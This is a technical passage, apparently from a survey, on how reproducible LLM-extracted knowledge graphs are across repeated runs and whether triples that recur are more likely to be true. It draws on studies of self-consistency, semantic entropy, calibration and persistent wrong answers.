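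For comparison, Giordano and Razniewski applied the measures to three runs on unrelated topics. The runs had no names in common and no close matches, but their average best similarity was still 0.44. A value of 0.89 should therefore be compared with 0.44, not with zero. The share of close matches is easier to interpret because it was zero for unrelated topics.

The Jaccard figure for Babylon, however, understates the overlap between runs. If two runs of equal size share half their entities, *J* is only 1/3, because it divides the number of shared entities by the size of the union, which is larger than either run. In general, the share of entities in common between two such runs is 2*J*/(1 + *J*). About 50 percent of the entities in one Babylon run therefore recur in another under exactly the same name, compared with 58 percent for *The Big Bang Theory* and 68 percent for the DAX 40.

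Counting close matches as well raises these shares by only about 8, 3 and 1 percentage points, so small differences in wording explain little of the disagreement between runs. Of the 1,060 entities in the first Babylon run that had no exact match in the second, only 152 had a close match.

A threshold of 0.95 does miss some entities that are the same. Giordano and Razniewski examined 20 of the entities that they found in the first run but not in the second:

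| Reason for the absence | Entities | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The entity that led to it was missing | 10 | Yahweh |
| It appeared under a slightly different name | 5 | "Marduk" instead of "God Marduk" |
| The triple that led to it was missing | 3 | Humbaba |
| The model classified it as a literal | 2 | "god of wisdom" |

If this small sample is typical, about a quarter of the missing entities are present under another name, and the true overlap between two Babylon runs is a little over 60 percent. When Hu and colleagues ran the GPTKB 2.0 procedure on ancient Babylon, they found 4,670 different names for 883 entities. They did not repeat that run, but because names vary so much on this topic, comparing repeated runs by entity instead of by name would measure overlap better.

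The most common reason is a missing link in the crawl, which is unrelated to how the model would describe the missing entity. The second run never queried the model about Yahweh. The same happened with the Celestial Bull, a creature from Babylonian myth. Eight of the ten runs never queried the model about it and so contain no triples about it, while the other two contain the same seven triples.

### How often the same triple recurs

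Entities are only the nodes of a graph. For a triple to recur exactly, its subject, predicate and object must all have the same wording. Giordano and Razniewski counted the runs in which each triple appeared.

| | Ancient Babylon | *The Big Bang Theory* | DAX 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples per run, on average | 11,671 | 1,137 | 1,656 |
| Different triples in all runs together | 53,320 | 4,631 | 5,999 |
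| In only one run | 32,461 | 2,706 | 3,023 |
| In at least three runs | 12,738 | 1,295 | 2,056 |
| In all ten runs | 1,160 | 171 | 302 |

The average overlap between two runs can be calculated from these counts. A triple that appears in *k* runs is shared by *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs of runs. Adding this over all the triples and dividing by the 45 possible pairs shows that two Babylon runs share about 4,220 triples on average, or 36 percent of an average run. The overlap is 43 percent for *The Big Bang Theory* and 47 percent for the DAX 40. Only about 10 percent of the triples in an average Babylon run appear in all ten runs.

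The overlap is just as low for Hammurabi, the seed of every Babylon run, so missing links in the crawl cannot fully explain it. The model received the same question about him ten times and returned between 14 and 40 triples each time. Two runs shared on average 10 to 11 of their roughly 28 triples about him, or 37 percent, and one pair shared only three.

The entry for Ereshkigal, the Babylonian goddess of the underworld, is much more stable. One run gave ten triples about her, and seven other runs contain all ten. A short list of basic facts leaves less room for variation than a long list about a famous king, where the model can choose from many facts and wordings.

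All these runs used temperature zero. Giordano and Razniewski did not try to separate the possible causes of the variation, but rounding differences that depend on a server's load are a likely one. Fixing the random seed would not remove these differences. Hydari and Iqbal explain that the seed controls only the random draw of tokens, and that the provider would also have to make each request's result independent of the other requests in its batch.

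Extracted graphs can also vary when the model is given a source text. *From Document Silos to Process Intelligence* (2026) describes a knowledge graph for pharmaceutical process development, which a language model extracts from documents. Two extractions from the same document at temperature zero found 83 and 86 entities, with some differences in the entities' descriptions. These two runs show that the output was not repeatable, but they are too few to estimate how much it varies.

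### Popular entities recur more often

Giordano and Razniewski grouped entities by popularity, measured by their number of statements in Wikidata. For Babylon, the share of close matches rose from 48.7 percent among entities missing from Wikidata to 72.3 percent among the most popular quarter. For the DAX 40, it rose from 50 percent to 81 percent in the second most popular quarter, then fell to 78 percent in the most popular.

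One likely reason is that many triples lead to a popular entity, so a crawl that misses one will usually reach the entity through another, while an obscure entity may depend on a single triple. This matters for the large graphs because 63 percent of the entities in the first GPTKB are missing from Wikidata. A second run would probably reproduce those entities least well, and evidence for them is also the hardest to find.

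### One hundred requests about Vannevar Bush

When Hu and colleagues built the first GPTKB, they tested repetition on a single entity by giving GPT-4o-mini the same request about Vannevar Bush 100 times. In 52 runs it returned about 21 triples, with a standard deviation of 1. In another 32 runs it returned about 38 triples, with a standard deviation of 6. Ten answers had a faulty format that the program could not read, and the paper does not account for the remaining six.

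The length of an entry can therefore vary much more than the size of a whole graph. The published entry for Bush has 41 triples, about twice as many as the most common kind of answer contains. Over thousands of entities, long and short answers largely balance out, which helps explain why total yield is so stable.

Hu and colleagues counted 1,116 triples in the 52 shorter answers, of which 79 were distinct, so each distinct triple appeared in 14 answers on average. The average overlap between two answers was still 0.67 because some triples were much more common than others. A few appeared in nearly every answer and made up most of each list, while many others appeared only once or twice.

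The overlap of 0.67 is also higher than the 37 percent for Hammurabi, but the two are not directly comparable because the models differ and Hu and colleagues compared only answers of similar length. Comparing a list of 21 triples with one of 38 would have given a lower figure.

### Changing the seed, temperature, model or language

Giordano and Razniewski next tested robustness by changing one setting at a time in the Babylon extraction. They tried ten seeds, including King Belshazzar and the Akkadian language, then did ten runs at a temperature of 1, then tried ten languages, and finally ran six models twice each.

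| What changed | Entities per run | Variation in yield | Jaccard similarity | Close matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,670 | 12% | 0.33 | 58.3% |
| Seed | 1,683 | 10% | 0.33 | 57.9% |
| Temperature | 1,706 | 8% | 0.32 | 57.2% |
| Model | 1,122 | 43% | 0.27 | 49.7% |
| Language, translated into English | 3,896 | 90% | 0.06 | 28.1% |

The row for models covers only the three whose runs ended.

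Changing the seed had almost no effect on how much the graphs differed. About four entities in ten had no close match between graphs grown from different seeds, but graphs grown from the same seed differed about as much. This supports Hu and colleagues' view that starting the large crawls from Vannevar Bush was an arbitrary but harmless choice, at least for a crawl that runs to completion.

The result for temperature is more surprising, because a temperature of 1 adds a random draw at every token. Perhaps the small differences at temperature 0 already grow so much during a crawl that extra randomness adds little. Giordano and Razniewski tested only temperatures 0 and 1, and did not vary the prompt's wording.

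Language had by far the largest effect. The Turkish run produced 412 entities, the Arabic one 859, the Russian one 6,016 and the Italian one 11,759. These size differences limit the possible overlap. Even if every Turkish entity were also in the Italian graph, the Jaccard similarity of the two graphs would be only 412/11,759, or 0.035. Machine translation lowers the overlap further because it can render the same name in several ways. With the original names and a multilingual embedding model, the share of close matches was 21.8 percent. The low scores are therefore good evidence that the language changes the graph, but weaker evidence that the model gives conflicting facts in different languages.

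The figures for models may be slightly too favourable. Three of the 15 pairs formed by the six runs compare a model with itself. The average also excludes the models that produced the most unusual graphs, because their runs did not end.

In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski compare models on a larger scale, but using encyclopedia articles instead of triples. They gave three models (GPT-5 Mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B) Vannevar Bush as the starting subject and compared about the first 120,000 articles from each. Only 7.3 percent of subjects appeared in all three collections. In smaller collections on set topics, the average Jaccard similarity between two models was 0.17 to 0.22, including 0.19 for ancient Babylon.

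Saeed and Razniewski attribute the 7.3 percent to real differences in what the models have stored and rule out noise in the crawl, citing the finding that changing the seed matters no more than repeating a run. But repeated runs also differ considerably, so some of the disagreement between models is probably ordinary variation. In the Babylon graphs, three runs of GPT-4.1-mini shared about 640 entities, or about 20 percent of all the entities in the three graphs. By this rough comparison, runs of one model agree much more than different models do, but still far from completely. The 120,000-article limit also lowers the overlap between models, since two models that would eventually reach the same subject might not both do so before the limit.

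### Extractions that never end

All 30 original runs with GPT-4.1-mini finished, and so did all the runs with other seeds or a higher temperature. The Babylon runs took about three hours and went about 20 steps from the seed. But in Italian, German and French, the same model was still finding new "entities" after 96 hours, when Giordano and Razniewski stopped the runs. Three of the five other models did not finish either.

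| Model | Runs that ended | Time per run | Triples per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 of 10 | 3 hours | 11,671 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 of 2 | 1 hour | 5,689 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2 of 2 | 1 hour | 4,131 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0 of 2 | stopped at 96 hours | 2.5 million |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 of 2 | stopped at 96 hours | 1.2 million |
| Teuken 7B | 0 of 2 | stopped at 96 hours | 16,550 |

The Italian run kept producing longer names for things it already had, such as "government of Elam during the Babylonian period" after "government of Elam". Llama 4 Scout invented Wikidata identifiers and treated them as entities. It also went off topic, to Iraq's central bank, founded in 1947. Teuken, a small model from a European project, repeatedly added a syllable to a king's name ("Nabu-mukin-zeri-mu-mu-mu"), and the program counted each longer version as a new entity. Teuken also often returned output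 in the wrong format, which interrupted its runs.

The amount of web text in a language does not seem to explain why the runs in three languages never ended. The runs in English, Spanish and Russian, which all have a lot of web text, did end, and Giordano and Razniewski found that the number of entities in a language correlated only weakly with the amount of web text in it. They suspect that a model's tendency to invent things plays a part.

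Whether a crawl runs out of entities also affects what a repeated run can show. If it does, the graph contains everything the procedure could reach in that run, but if it is stopped early, the graph also depends on the order in which the crawl visited entities. None of the three large GPTKB graphs comes from a completed crawl. A general crawl might never finish, because a single subject about which the model can keep inventing entities would be enough to keep it going.

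Giordano and Razniewski infer from the small graphs that a crawl should exhaust a topic within about 20 steps of reaching it. By this rule, a general crawl finishes only the topics it reaches at least about 20 steps before it stops. The first GPTKB stopped after ten steps, so it probably did not finish any topic.

### Keeping only what recurs

Running the extraction several times and keeping only what the runs have in common can produce a more stable graph. Giordano and Razniewski split nine of the Babylon runs into three groups of three and kept the entities that appeared in every run of a group, which left sets of 689, 564 and 671 entities. The share of close matches between these sets was 75 percent, up from 58.3 percent between single runs, and the average best similarity rose from 0.89 to 0.94.

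This improvement requires three runs per set, and each set is only 34 to 41 percent as large as an average run. Even then, a quarter of the entities have no close match in the next set. Intersection also favours popular entities, which recur more often, so it removes much of the obscure material that distinguishes an extracted graph from Wikidata.

For the graphs they released, Giordano and Razniewski used a milder rule, keeping every triple that appeared in at least three of the ten runs. They chose three by plotting how many triples remain at each threshold, drawing a straight line between the ends of the curve, and taking the point farthest from that line. This "elbow" marks where the curve stops falling steeply. The released Babylon graph has 12,738 triples, which is slightly more than an average run but only 24 percent of the 53,320 that the ten runs produced together.

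The rule removes one-off statements but does not settle disagreements between runs. If six runs gave a painter's birthplace as Graz and four gave it as Linz, the released graph would contain both. Giordano and Razniewski deliberately left factual accuracy out of the study, so they did not measure whether recurring triples are true more often than those the rule removes.

### Stable scores and stable statements

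Giordano and Razniewski ran each of 20 models five times on BeQu, their benchmark with a fixed body of evidence, and scored the accuracy of each run. GPT-5.4's precision averaged 0.844, with a standard deviation of 0.006. Gemma 3 4B, the least accurate model, averaged 0.276, with a larger but still small standard deviation of 0.021.

Most of this small spread may be sampling error. The judge checked 1,000 triples from each run. If Gemma's real precision were exactly 0.276 every time, the choice of triples alone would produce a standard deviation of about

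√(0.276 × 0.724 / 1,000) = 0.014.

With only five runs, a measured value of 0.021 is compatible with no real change in precision at all.

But the score could stay at about 27.6 percent even if Gemma wrote a largely new set of triples in each run. Similarly, if 27.6 percent of the million marbles in a barrel are white, every random handful of 1,000 will contain roughly 276 white ones, although two handfuls will have almost no marbles in common. The Babylon runs show a milder form of this, with yield varying by only 12 percent while two runs share 36 percent of their triples.

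The scores were stable enough for Giordano and Razniewski to sort the 20 models into nine tiers whose differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Finding out whether the models repeat the same statements would require comparing the triples from the five runs directly.

### Consistency within one graph

A single run is enough to check internal consistency. A simple test is whether symmetric relations, such as marriage, appear in both directions. In GPTKB v1.5, Ghosh and colleagues found both directions for only 16 percent of spouse triples. Sibling triples had the highest share among the most frequent symmetric relations, at 23 percent. The share for spouses was even lower in the first GPTKB, where Hu and colleagues found that only 8,000 of 318,000 spouse triples were symmetric. They also found that only 6,000 of 61,000 *parent_company* triples had a matching *subsidiary* triple.

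A more thorough crawl would not have filled in most of the missing directions. When Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for the missing direction of 100 marriages, it gave the expected name in only 9 cases. In 78 others it gave a different name. Unless the person married more than once, that answer contradicts the marriage already recorded, and at least one of the two is false.

Other inconsistencies come from how the graph identifies entities. In v1.5, Eliza Hamilton is listed as the spouse of the character Alexander Hamilton in the play *Hamilton*, but her entry describes the historical person. Ghosh and colleagues found more than 4,000 family triples that link fictional characters with real people. When two entities with the same name share an entry, it tends to describe the more prominent one. They also found 112,000 subjects whose aliases have separate entries, so at least 2 percent of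 the entities are duplicates.

Merging relation names caused the opposite problem, making some asymmetric relations look symmetric. The pipeline combined "founder" with "founder of", so a company can appear as the founder of the person who founded it, even if the model stated both facts correctly.

Inconsistency in the *children* relation is harder to attribute to the pipeline. The relation's object is sometimes a child's name and sometimes a number, which Ghosh and colleagues take as a sign that the model is inconsistent. But the two forms need not conflict, since a person can have three children, one of them called Anna. All these figures come from a single run, so we don't know whether a second extraction would record the same marriages for only one spouse.

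## Does repetition make a statement more likely to be true?

Giordano and Razniewski's released graph of ancient Babylon contains only the triples that at least three of ten runs produced. If true triples recur more often than false ones, this rule makes the graph more accurate as well as more stable. There is good reason to expect they do, because a model trained on thousands of texts that state a fact should produce it in nearly every run, while its guesses may vary between runs. Several widely used methods for detecting a model's errors depend on this difference.

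### Voting, checking and entropy

In 2022, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues at Google introduced self-consistency, a form of voting. A model works through the same problem several times at a temperature above zero, and a program discards the reasoning and keeps the most common final answer. The method suits arithmetic because correct solutions all end in the same number, while mistakes tend to end in different ones. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) puts the gain over a single attempt at 5 to 17 percentage points.

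Adding more runs to a majority vote makes the model's most common answer more likely to win, whether or not it is correct. For the minor painter from Graz, the model gives Graz as the birthplace in 60 percent of runs and Linz in 40 percent. A majority vote over 11 runs will pick Graz about 75 percent of the time, and a vote over several hundred will almost always pick it. If the model had given Linz in 60 percent of runs instead, the larger vote would almost always pick Linz.

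SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales published in 2023, uses repetition to find errors in a longer text. It has the model write more passages from the same prompt and measures how well they support each sentence of the original. A sentence that gives Linz as a painter's birthplace scores badly if most of the other passages give Graz. The method needs no outside evidence or access to the model's probabilities.

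Semantic entropy, also from 2023, is the work of Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar. It groups sampled answers by meaning, so that "Graz" and "He was born in Graz" count as one answer. If a share *p*ᵢ of the samples falls into group *i*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ.

Ten answers have an entropy of 0 if they all mean the same thing, 0.67 if six are Graz and four are Linz, and 2.30 if they all differ in meaning. High entropy is a warning that the answer may be wrong.

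### How well agreement predicts correctness

All these methods assume that correct answers resemble one another more than incorrect ones do. In *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) turned this assumption into hypotheses that can be tested statistically. The most useful is that a correct answer is, on average, more similar to all the other answers to the same question than an incorrect one is. It can be applied without knowing which answers are correct. They tested eight datasets, covering question answering, summarization and the translation of questions into database queries, and found that this hypothesis often held. But because the result concerns averages, a dataset can pass the test even if it contains many questions that the model always answers with the same wrong answer. Those questions produce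 no correct answers to compare with the wrong ones.

Evidence on short factual questions is more directly relevant to triples, because answering such a question is much like supplying the missing object of a triple. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. It contains 4,326 questions with one indisputable answer each, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. They put each question to several models 100 times at a temperature of 1 and identified the most common answer. In every model, the more often that answer came up, the more likely it was to be correct. For OpenAI's o1-preview, the answer's frequency roughly matched its accuracy, so an answer that came up 70 times in 100 was right about 70 percent of the time.

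A model with this property is called calibrated. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why calibration might arise without anyone aiming for it. Suppose a model gives its most common answer 70 percent of the time on questions where that answer is right only 60 percent of the time. It would predict its training text better if it gave the answer less often, and training should make such easy improvements. This explanation applies only if the model can estimate, before it starts to answer, how likely it is to give each answer. In tests on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, those trained only to predict text were well calibrated when they answered directly. Reinforcement learning to follow instructions broke the calibration, and so did reasoning step by step before answering.

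The models behind the GPTKB graphs have all had further training to follow instructions, so we can't assume that the share of runs containing a triple is its probability of being true. But calibration can evidently survive such training, because o1-preview also had it and reasons before it answers, and the frequency of its answers still matched their accuracy on SimpleQA.

Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, tested models on 7,731 triples from Wikidata. They wrote each triple as a sentence in five wordings and had models choose the object from a fixed list, for example whether the Pakistani politician Balach Marri died in Afghanistan or Iran. They graded measures of confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and always stating 50 percent gives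 0.25.

| Model | One wording, model's probability | Share of wordings that agree | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.130 | 0.110 | 0.076 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.155 | 0.153 | 0.095 |
| OPT 125M | 0.241 | 0.273 | 0.130 |

Agreement alone was about as good as the model's own probability, or slightly better, except in small models such as OPT 125M, where it was worse than always stating 50 percent. Agreement weighted by the model's probability did much better than either. A program that only counts recurring triples therefore discards useful information if the provider also reveals token probabilities. However, a model choosing from a fixed list of objects has far fewer ways to be wrong than one doing open extraction.

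Voting helps with recall as well as reasoning. Hoshino, Honda and Zhang (2026), in *Does Self-Consistency Improve the Recall of Encyclopedic Knowledge?*, divided the MMLU test into questions that mainly need reasoning and questions that mainly need recall, and found that voting improved results on both.

A program can also use agreement to decide when to give no answer, which is closer to what a filter on triples does. Mehta had four models answer 200 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. The models worked as agents, with tools to search for and read the paragraphs, and ran ten times on each question.

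| Model | Accuracy of one run | Majority of three runs | Only when all three agree | Share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 65% |

For three of the four models, discarding the answers on which runs disagreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points but left almost half the questions unanswered. Voting raised accuracy by at most 2 points. For Gemini, even full agreement among three runs was almost no evidence that an answer was correct.

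### What one repetition is worth

Bayes' rule gives the value of a repetition exactly. Let *μ* be the share of triples in a first run that are true, *a* the probability that a true triple recurs in a second run, and *b* the probability that a false one does. The share of recurring triples that are true is then

*P*(true | recurs) = *μa* / (*μa* + (1 − *μ*)*b*).

Suppose 75 percent of the triples are true, and a true triple recurs in a second run with probability 0.6 and a false one with probability 0.3. The 75 percent is close to what Hu and colleagues measured for GPTKB v1.5, but the other two numbers are made up for illustration. Out of 1,000 triples, 750 are true, and 450 of these recur. Of the 250 false triples, 75 recur. That makes 525 recurring triples, of which 450, or 85.7 percent, are true.

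If false triples also recurred with probability 0.6, the second run would repeat 450 true triples and 150 false ones. The repeated triples would still be 75 percent true, so repetition would not help us tell true triples from false ones. The effect of repetition depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*. In the first case the ratio is 2, which doubles the odds that a recurring triple is true from 3:1 to 6:1. If the ratio is below 1, recurring triples are less accurate than the rest. This could happen if a model always gives the same popular misconceptions but words the true details differently each time.

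The formula also gives the accuracy of the triples that don't recur. In the example, 300 of these 475 are true, or 63 percent. A filter that deletes them removes 300 true statements along with 175 false ones.

### Why more runs stop helping

Each further repetition would double the odds that a triple is true only if every false triple had the same modest chance of reappearing. Five repetitions would then turn odds of 3 to 1 into 96 to 1, and a few runs would be enough to make almost any graph accurate.

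Suppose instead, again with made-up numbers, that 100 of the 250 false triples are fixed errors, which recur with probability 0.6, the same as true triples. The other 150 are scattered errors, which recur with probability 0.1. The average probability for false triples is still 0.3.

| Further runs that all contain the triple | True, if all errors recur with probability 0.3 | True, if 40% of errors are fixed |
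|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 1 | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 92.3% | 87.8% |
| 3 | 96.0% | 88.2% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 88.2% |

The scattered errors soon disappear, but each new run repeats the fixed errors as readily as the truths. However many runs are added, precision among the recurring triples cannot pass

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.4) = 0.88.

In general, the ceiling is *μ* / (*μ* + (1 − *μ*)*φ*), where *φ* is the share of false triples that are fixed errors. Enough runs will remove every false triple if *φ* is 0, but no number of runs will remove any if *φ* is 1.

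The first repetition gives the same result in both columns, so a large improvement from one extra run doesn't mean the next will bring another. Estimating *φ* also requires checking triples that recur in every run against outside evidence, because repetition alone can't determine it.

### When several reports count as more than one

Philosophers have studied the same problem with human witnesses. In 1946, C. I. Lewis pointed out that when several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, their agreement can make it very probable, because they are unlikely to have all invented the same thing. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, and separately Erik Olsson, later used probability theory to work out when such agreement supports a claim. Each report must have some credibility by itself, meaning that a witness is more likely to make the claim if it is true than if it is false. The reports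 must also be independent. In the standard version, this means that once we know whether the claim is true, knowing one witness's report does not help us predict another's. A report copied from another witness fails this condition and adds no support.

A capable model's statements have some credibility, but repeated runs are not independent evidence because they all come from the same parameters. If the model has stored a wrong birthplace, repeated runs are likely to give the same wrong city. Rerunning the model to check a statement resembles Wittgenstein's example, in *Philosophical Investigations*, of a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure its reports are true. A second model is more like a different newspaper, although different models can also share errors.

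The runs are independent in a different sense. Let *p* be the probability that the model produces a given triple in any one run. Once *p* is fixed, the runs are like separate tosses of the same coin. More runs only give a better estimate of *p*. Even unlimited runs, which would give *p* exactly, would not show what share of the triples with that *p* are true.

In the Babylon runs, *p* seems to vary enormously between triples, with the model producing some nearly every time and others hardly ever. Two runs share about 36 percent of their triples. If every triple had the same 36 percent chance of recurring, only about one triple from an average run would have appeared in all ten, but 1,160 did.

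Perfect calibration would solve the problem, because answers that always recur would always be right. A fixed error is a calibration failure at the highest probabilities. But calibration concerns the choice between answers to one question, such as Graz or Linz. In an open extraction, *p* also depends on whether the model produces any triple on the topic. A true triple about one of Hammurabi's lesser canals may have a low *p* just because the model had many other facts to list.

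### Stable wrong answers

The ceiling depends on how often models repeat their mistakes. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2024), in *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?*, measured this for 26 models. They used 3,000 questions with answers in Wikipedia, which the models had very probably seen in training. After a model answered a question, they gave it 20 multiple-choice versions, each offering its original answer, three alternatives and "unsure". An answer's consistency is the share of these versions in which the model chose it again.

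| Model | Consistency when right | Consistency when wrong | Correct, all answers | Correct, repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 94% | 78% | 62% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87% | 62% | 67% | 74% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 89% | 53% | 44% | 57% |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 92% | 82% | 34% | 37% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published figures and exclude questions on which the model gave no real answer. The final column gives the accuracy that would result from keeping an answer only if the model chose it again in one multiple-choice question. For Llama 3 70B, the ratio of *a* to *b* is only 94 to 78, or 1.2, and this filter would raise accuracy by 4 points. For Llama 3 8B, it would raise accuracy by 13 points. Across the 26 models, those that were most consistent when right also tended to be most consistent when wrong, and larger models repeated their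 mistakes more.

These questions are similar in content to triples, but the model chooses from a list of options that includes its earlier answer. This may make the answer easier to repeat than if the model had to produce it again from scratch, so wrong answers may be less stable across repeated extractions.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models repeat the same wrong answer. They counted a wrong answer as a "self-consistent error" if the model gave it at temperature 0 and gave answers with the same meaning in all 15 further samples at temperature 0.5. The questions came from TriviaQA (trivia) and SciQ (science). Across nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes, errors that varied between samples were much rarer in larger models, but self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common.

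If this holds for triples, filtering by repetition will help less as models improve. In the invented example, 1,000 triples contain 100 fixed and 150 scattered errors, and removing all the scattered errors and nothing else raises precision from 75 to 88 percent. A stronger model with the same 100 fixed errors but only 50 scattered ones would start at 85 percent and could reach at most 89.5 percent.

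Tan and colleagues also tested whether semantic entropy could detect the errors. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, it was 0.92 for scattered errors and 0.52 for self-consistent ones. The 0.52 was nearly guaranteed, since they had selected errors that don't vary. A more informative result came from a method that doesn't count repetitions, in which the model judges whether its own answer is true. On the same measure, this method scored 0.80 for scattered errors and 0.68 for self-consistent ones.

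Amador Díaz López (2026), in *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that start from a fully masked text and fill it in over many steps, not necessarily from left to right. Four such models answered 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, 20 times per question. All 20 runs agreed in 84 percent of the 1,600 combinations of model and question. There were 78 stable wrong answers, 13.4 percent of all errors.

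The 13.4 percent figure greatly understates how often errors recurred, because an answer counted as stable only if it also settled early within each run. If 78 errors were 13.4 percent of the total, there were about 582 errors. The most common answer appeared in fewer than 90 percent of the runs in only 169 combinations. Even if the model was wrong in all of these, at least 413 errors, or 71 percent, recurred in 90 percent of the runs or more. Still, each additional 10 points of agreement between runs was associated with 39 percent higher odds of a correct answer.

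However, these were reasoning tasks: multiple-choice questions, school arithmetic and true-or-false logical expressions. With two or four possible answers, a model can easily repeat the same wrong one. A triple's object can be any of millions of things, so wrong objects can vary far more, and the 71 percent figure is a poor guide to extracted graphs.

The agents in Mehta's study also had stable failures. On hard questions, there were 61 cases in which a model counted as consistent because it used at most two different sequences of actions across its ten runs, whether or not its answers matched. The scoring program marked 52 of these cases wrong, but about 30 percent of the 52 were mismatches in wording, such as "Kelly Osbourne" for "Kelly Lee Osbourne", which leaves about 36 real errors. A high error rate was also to be expected, because hard questions were defined as those that the four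 models mostly got wrong. The agents could look up facts in the paragraphs provided, so many of the errors were probably failures of search or reasoning rather than of stored knowledge.

Over all 200 questions, 61 percent of Claude's errors were consistent in this way, compared with 25 percent of Llama's. In a graph with 75 percent true triples, the ceiling would be 92 percent if *φ* were 25 percent, 83 percent if it were 61 percent, and 81 percent if it were 71 percent, the figure from the diffusion models. Nobody has measured *φ* for extracted triples, but these values show how much the ceiling depends on it.

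### Popularity as a common cause

Repetition can also correlate with truth without being direct evidence of it. If training texts mention an entity often, the model is likely both to reproduce triples about it and to get them right. The following invented example has 500 triples about popular entities and 500 about obscure ones. Within each group, true and false triples are equally likely to recur.

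| | Popular | Obscure | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| True | 450 (90%) | 300 (60%) | 750 (75%) |
| Triples that recur | 400 | 150 | 550 |
| True among those that recur | 360 (90%) | 90 (60%) | 450 (82%) |

Keeping only recurring triples raises precision from 75 to 82 percent, but only because the filter keeps a larger share of triples about popular entities, which are more often correct. Among triples about popular entities, or among those about obscure ones, a triple that recurs is no more likely to be true than one that doesn't. A reader who looks up an obscure composer in the filtered graph still faces a 40 percent chance of error per triple, and may be wrongly reassured by the repetition.

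Popular entities recur more often in the small graphs, but popularity had only a modest effect on accuracy when Giordano and Razniewski tested it in BeQu. Keeping only the most popular of their three groups would raise precision by just 3 points for GPT-5.4 and 8 points for DeepSeek V3.2, so a repetition filter that worked only by favoring popular entities could gain no more than that. Popularity could therefore explain part of a filter's success with DeepSeek but very little with GPT-5.4, at least among entities that have a Wikipedia article.

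An entity's popularity is only a rough measure of how often texts state a particular fact about it. Many texts mention Albert Einstein, but few name the street he lived on in Bern. The fact's frequency in the training text is more likely to be the common cause than the entity's popularity, and no study of extracted graphs has controlled for it.

The closest test is again Mehta's, which controlled for the difficulty of each question. Across all questions, models were 18 to 45 points more accurate when they behaved consistently than when they did not. On easy questions, the gap shrank to 17 points for Gemini, 11 for Llama and 7 for GPT-5, and disappeared for Claude. Difficulty therefore explains much of the link between consistency and correctness, but apparently not all of it. The control may be too strict, because Mehta measured difficulty by how often the same four models were right, which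 removes some of the variation in accuracy that consistency is supposed to predict.

### Filtering triples by how often they recur

One could test this directly by extracting a graph several times, grouping the triples by how many runs contain them, and checking a sample from each group for truth. No published study appears to have done this. Cohen and colleagues filtered objects by agreement between differently worded prompts but didn't test how accuracy changes with the number of repetitions. Giordano and Razniewski counted recurrences across ten runs without checking whether the triples were true. In BeQu, they checked triples from five runs per model but reported only averages over the runs.

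The closest work is *ReWiSe*, in which Albert-Roulhac and Zouaq describe the system that won the 2025 LM-KBC challenge. In this challenge, a model receives a subject and a relation and has to list all the objects. For example, given Kenya and *countryLandBordersCountry*, it should list Ethiopia, Somalia, South Sudan, Tanzania and Uganda. All entrants had to use the open model Qwen3-8B, without fine-tuning or outside texts. ReWiSe generated 20 answers to each question and counted how many of them named each object. For relations that can have any number of objects, it kept each object whose share of the answers was above a threshold tuned for that relation. If Uganda appeared in 19 answers and Sudan, which does not border Kenya, in 4, a threshold of one half would keep Uganda and drop Sudan.

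ReWiSe reached an F1 of 44 percent, compared with 21 percent for the organizers' baseline. This is the best available evidence that counting repetitions can improve a knowledge graph, but the system also gave the model worked examples of reasoning, such as going around a country's borders by compass direction, and these account for part of the gain. The F1 score doesn't measure how many of the objects at each frequency were true. The six relations were fixed in advance, whereas GPTKB has hundreds of thousands, and some answers were tuned on similar questions.

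For the 2026 competition, *REAP* (Bui, Do and Nguyen, 2026) borrowed much of this approach but dropped the voting. The paper describes voting as resource-intensive and notes that confident but incorrect chains of reasoning can dominate the vote. The system reached an F1 of 62 percent on the same six relations. It used Mistral Small, which has three times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B, so the higher score doesn't show that voting was useless. For one relation, the winners of an award, the system still repeated queries, but it merged the lists to find more names instead of keeping only the names that recurred.

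REAP handles doubtful answers by instructing the model to return an empty list if the property does not exist or the evidence for it is insufficient. Without this instruction, F1 on the validation questions fell from 65 to 57 percent, mainly because the model gave places of death for living people and stock exchanges for private companies. Adding the instruction takes much less compute than 20 runs, but neither the instruction nor a vote can catch an error that the model makes without any sign of uncertainty.

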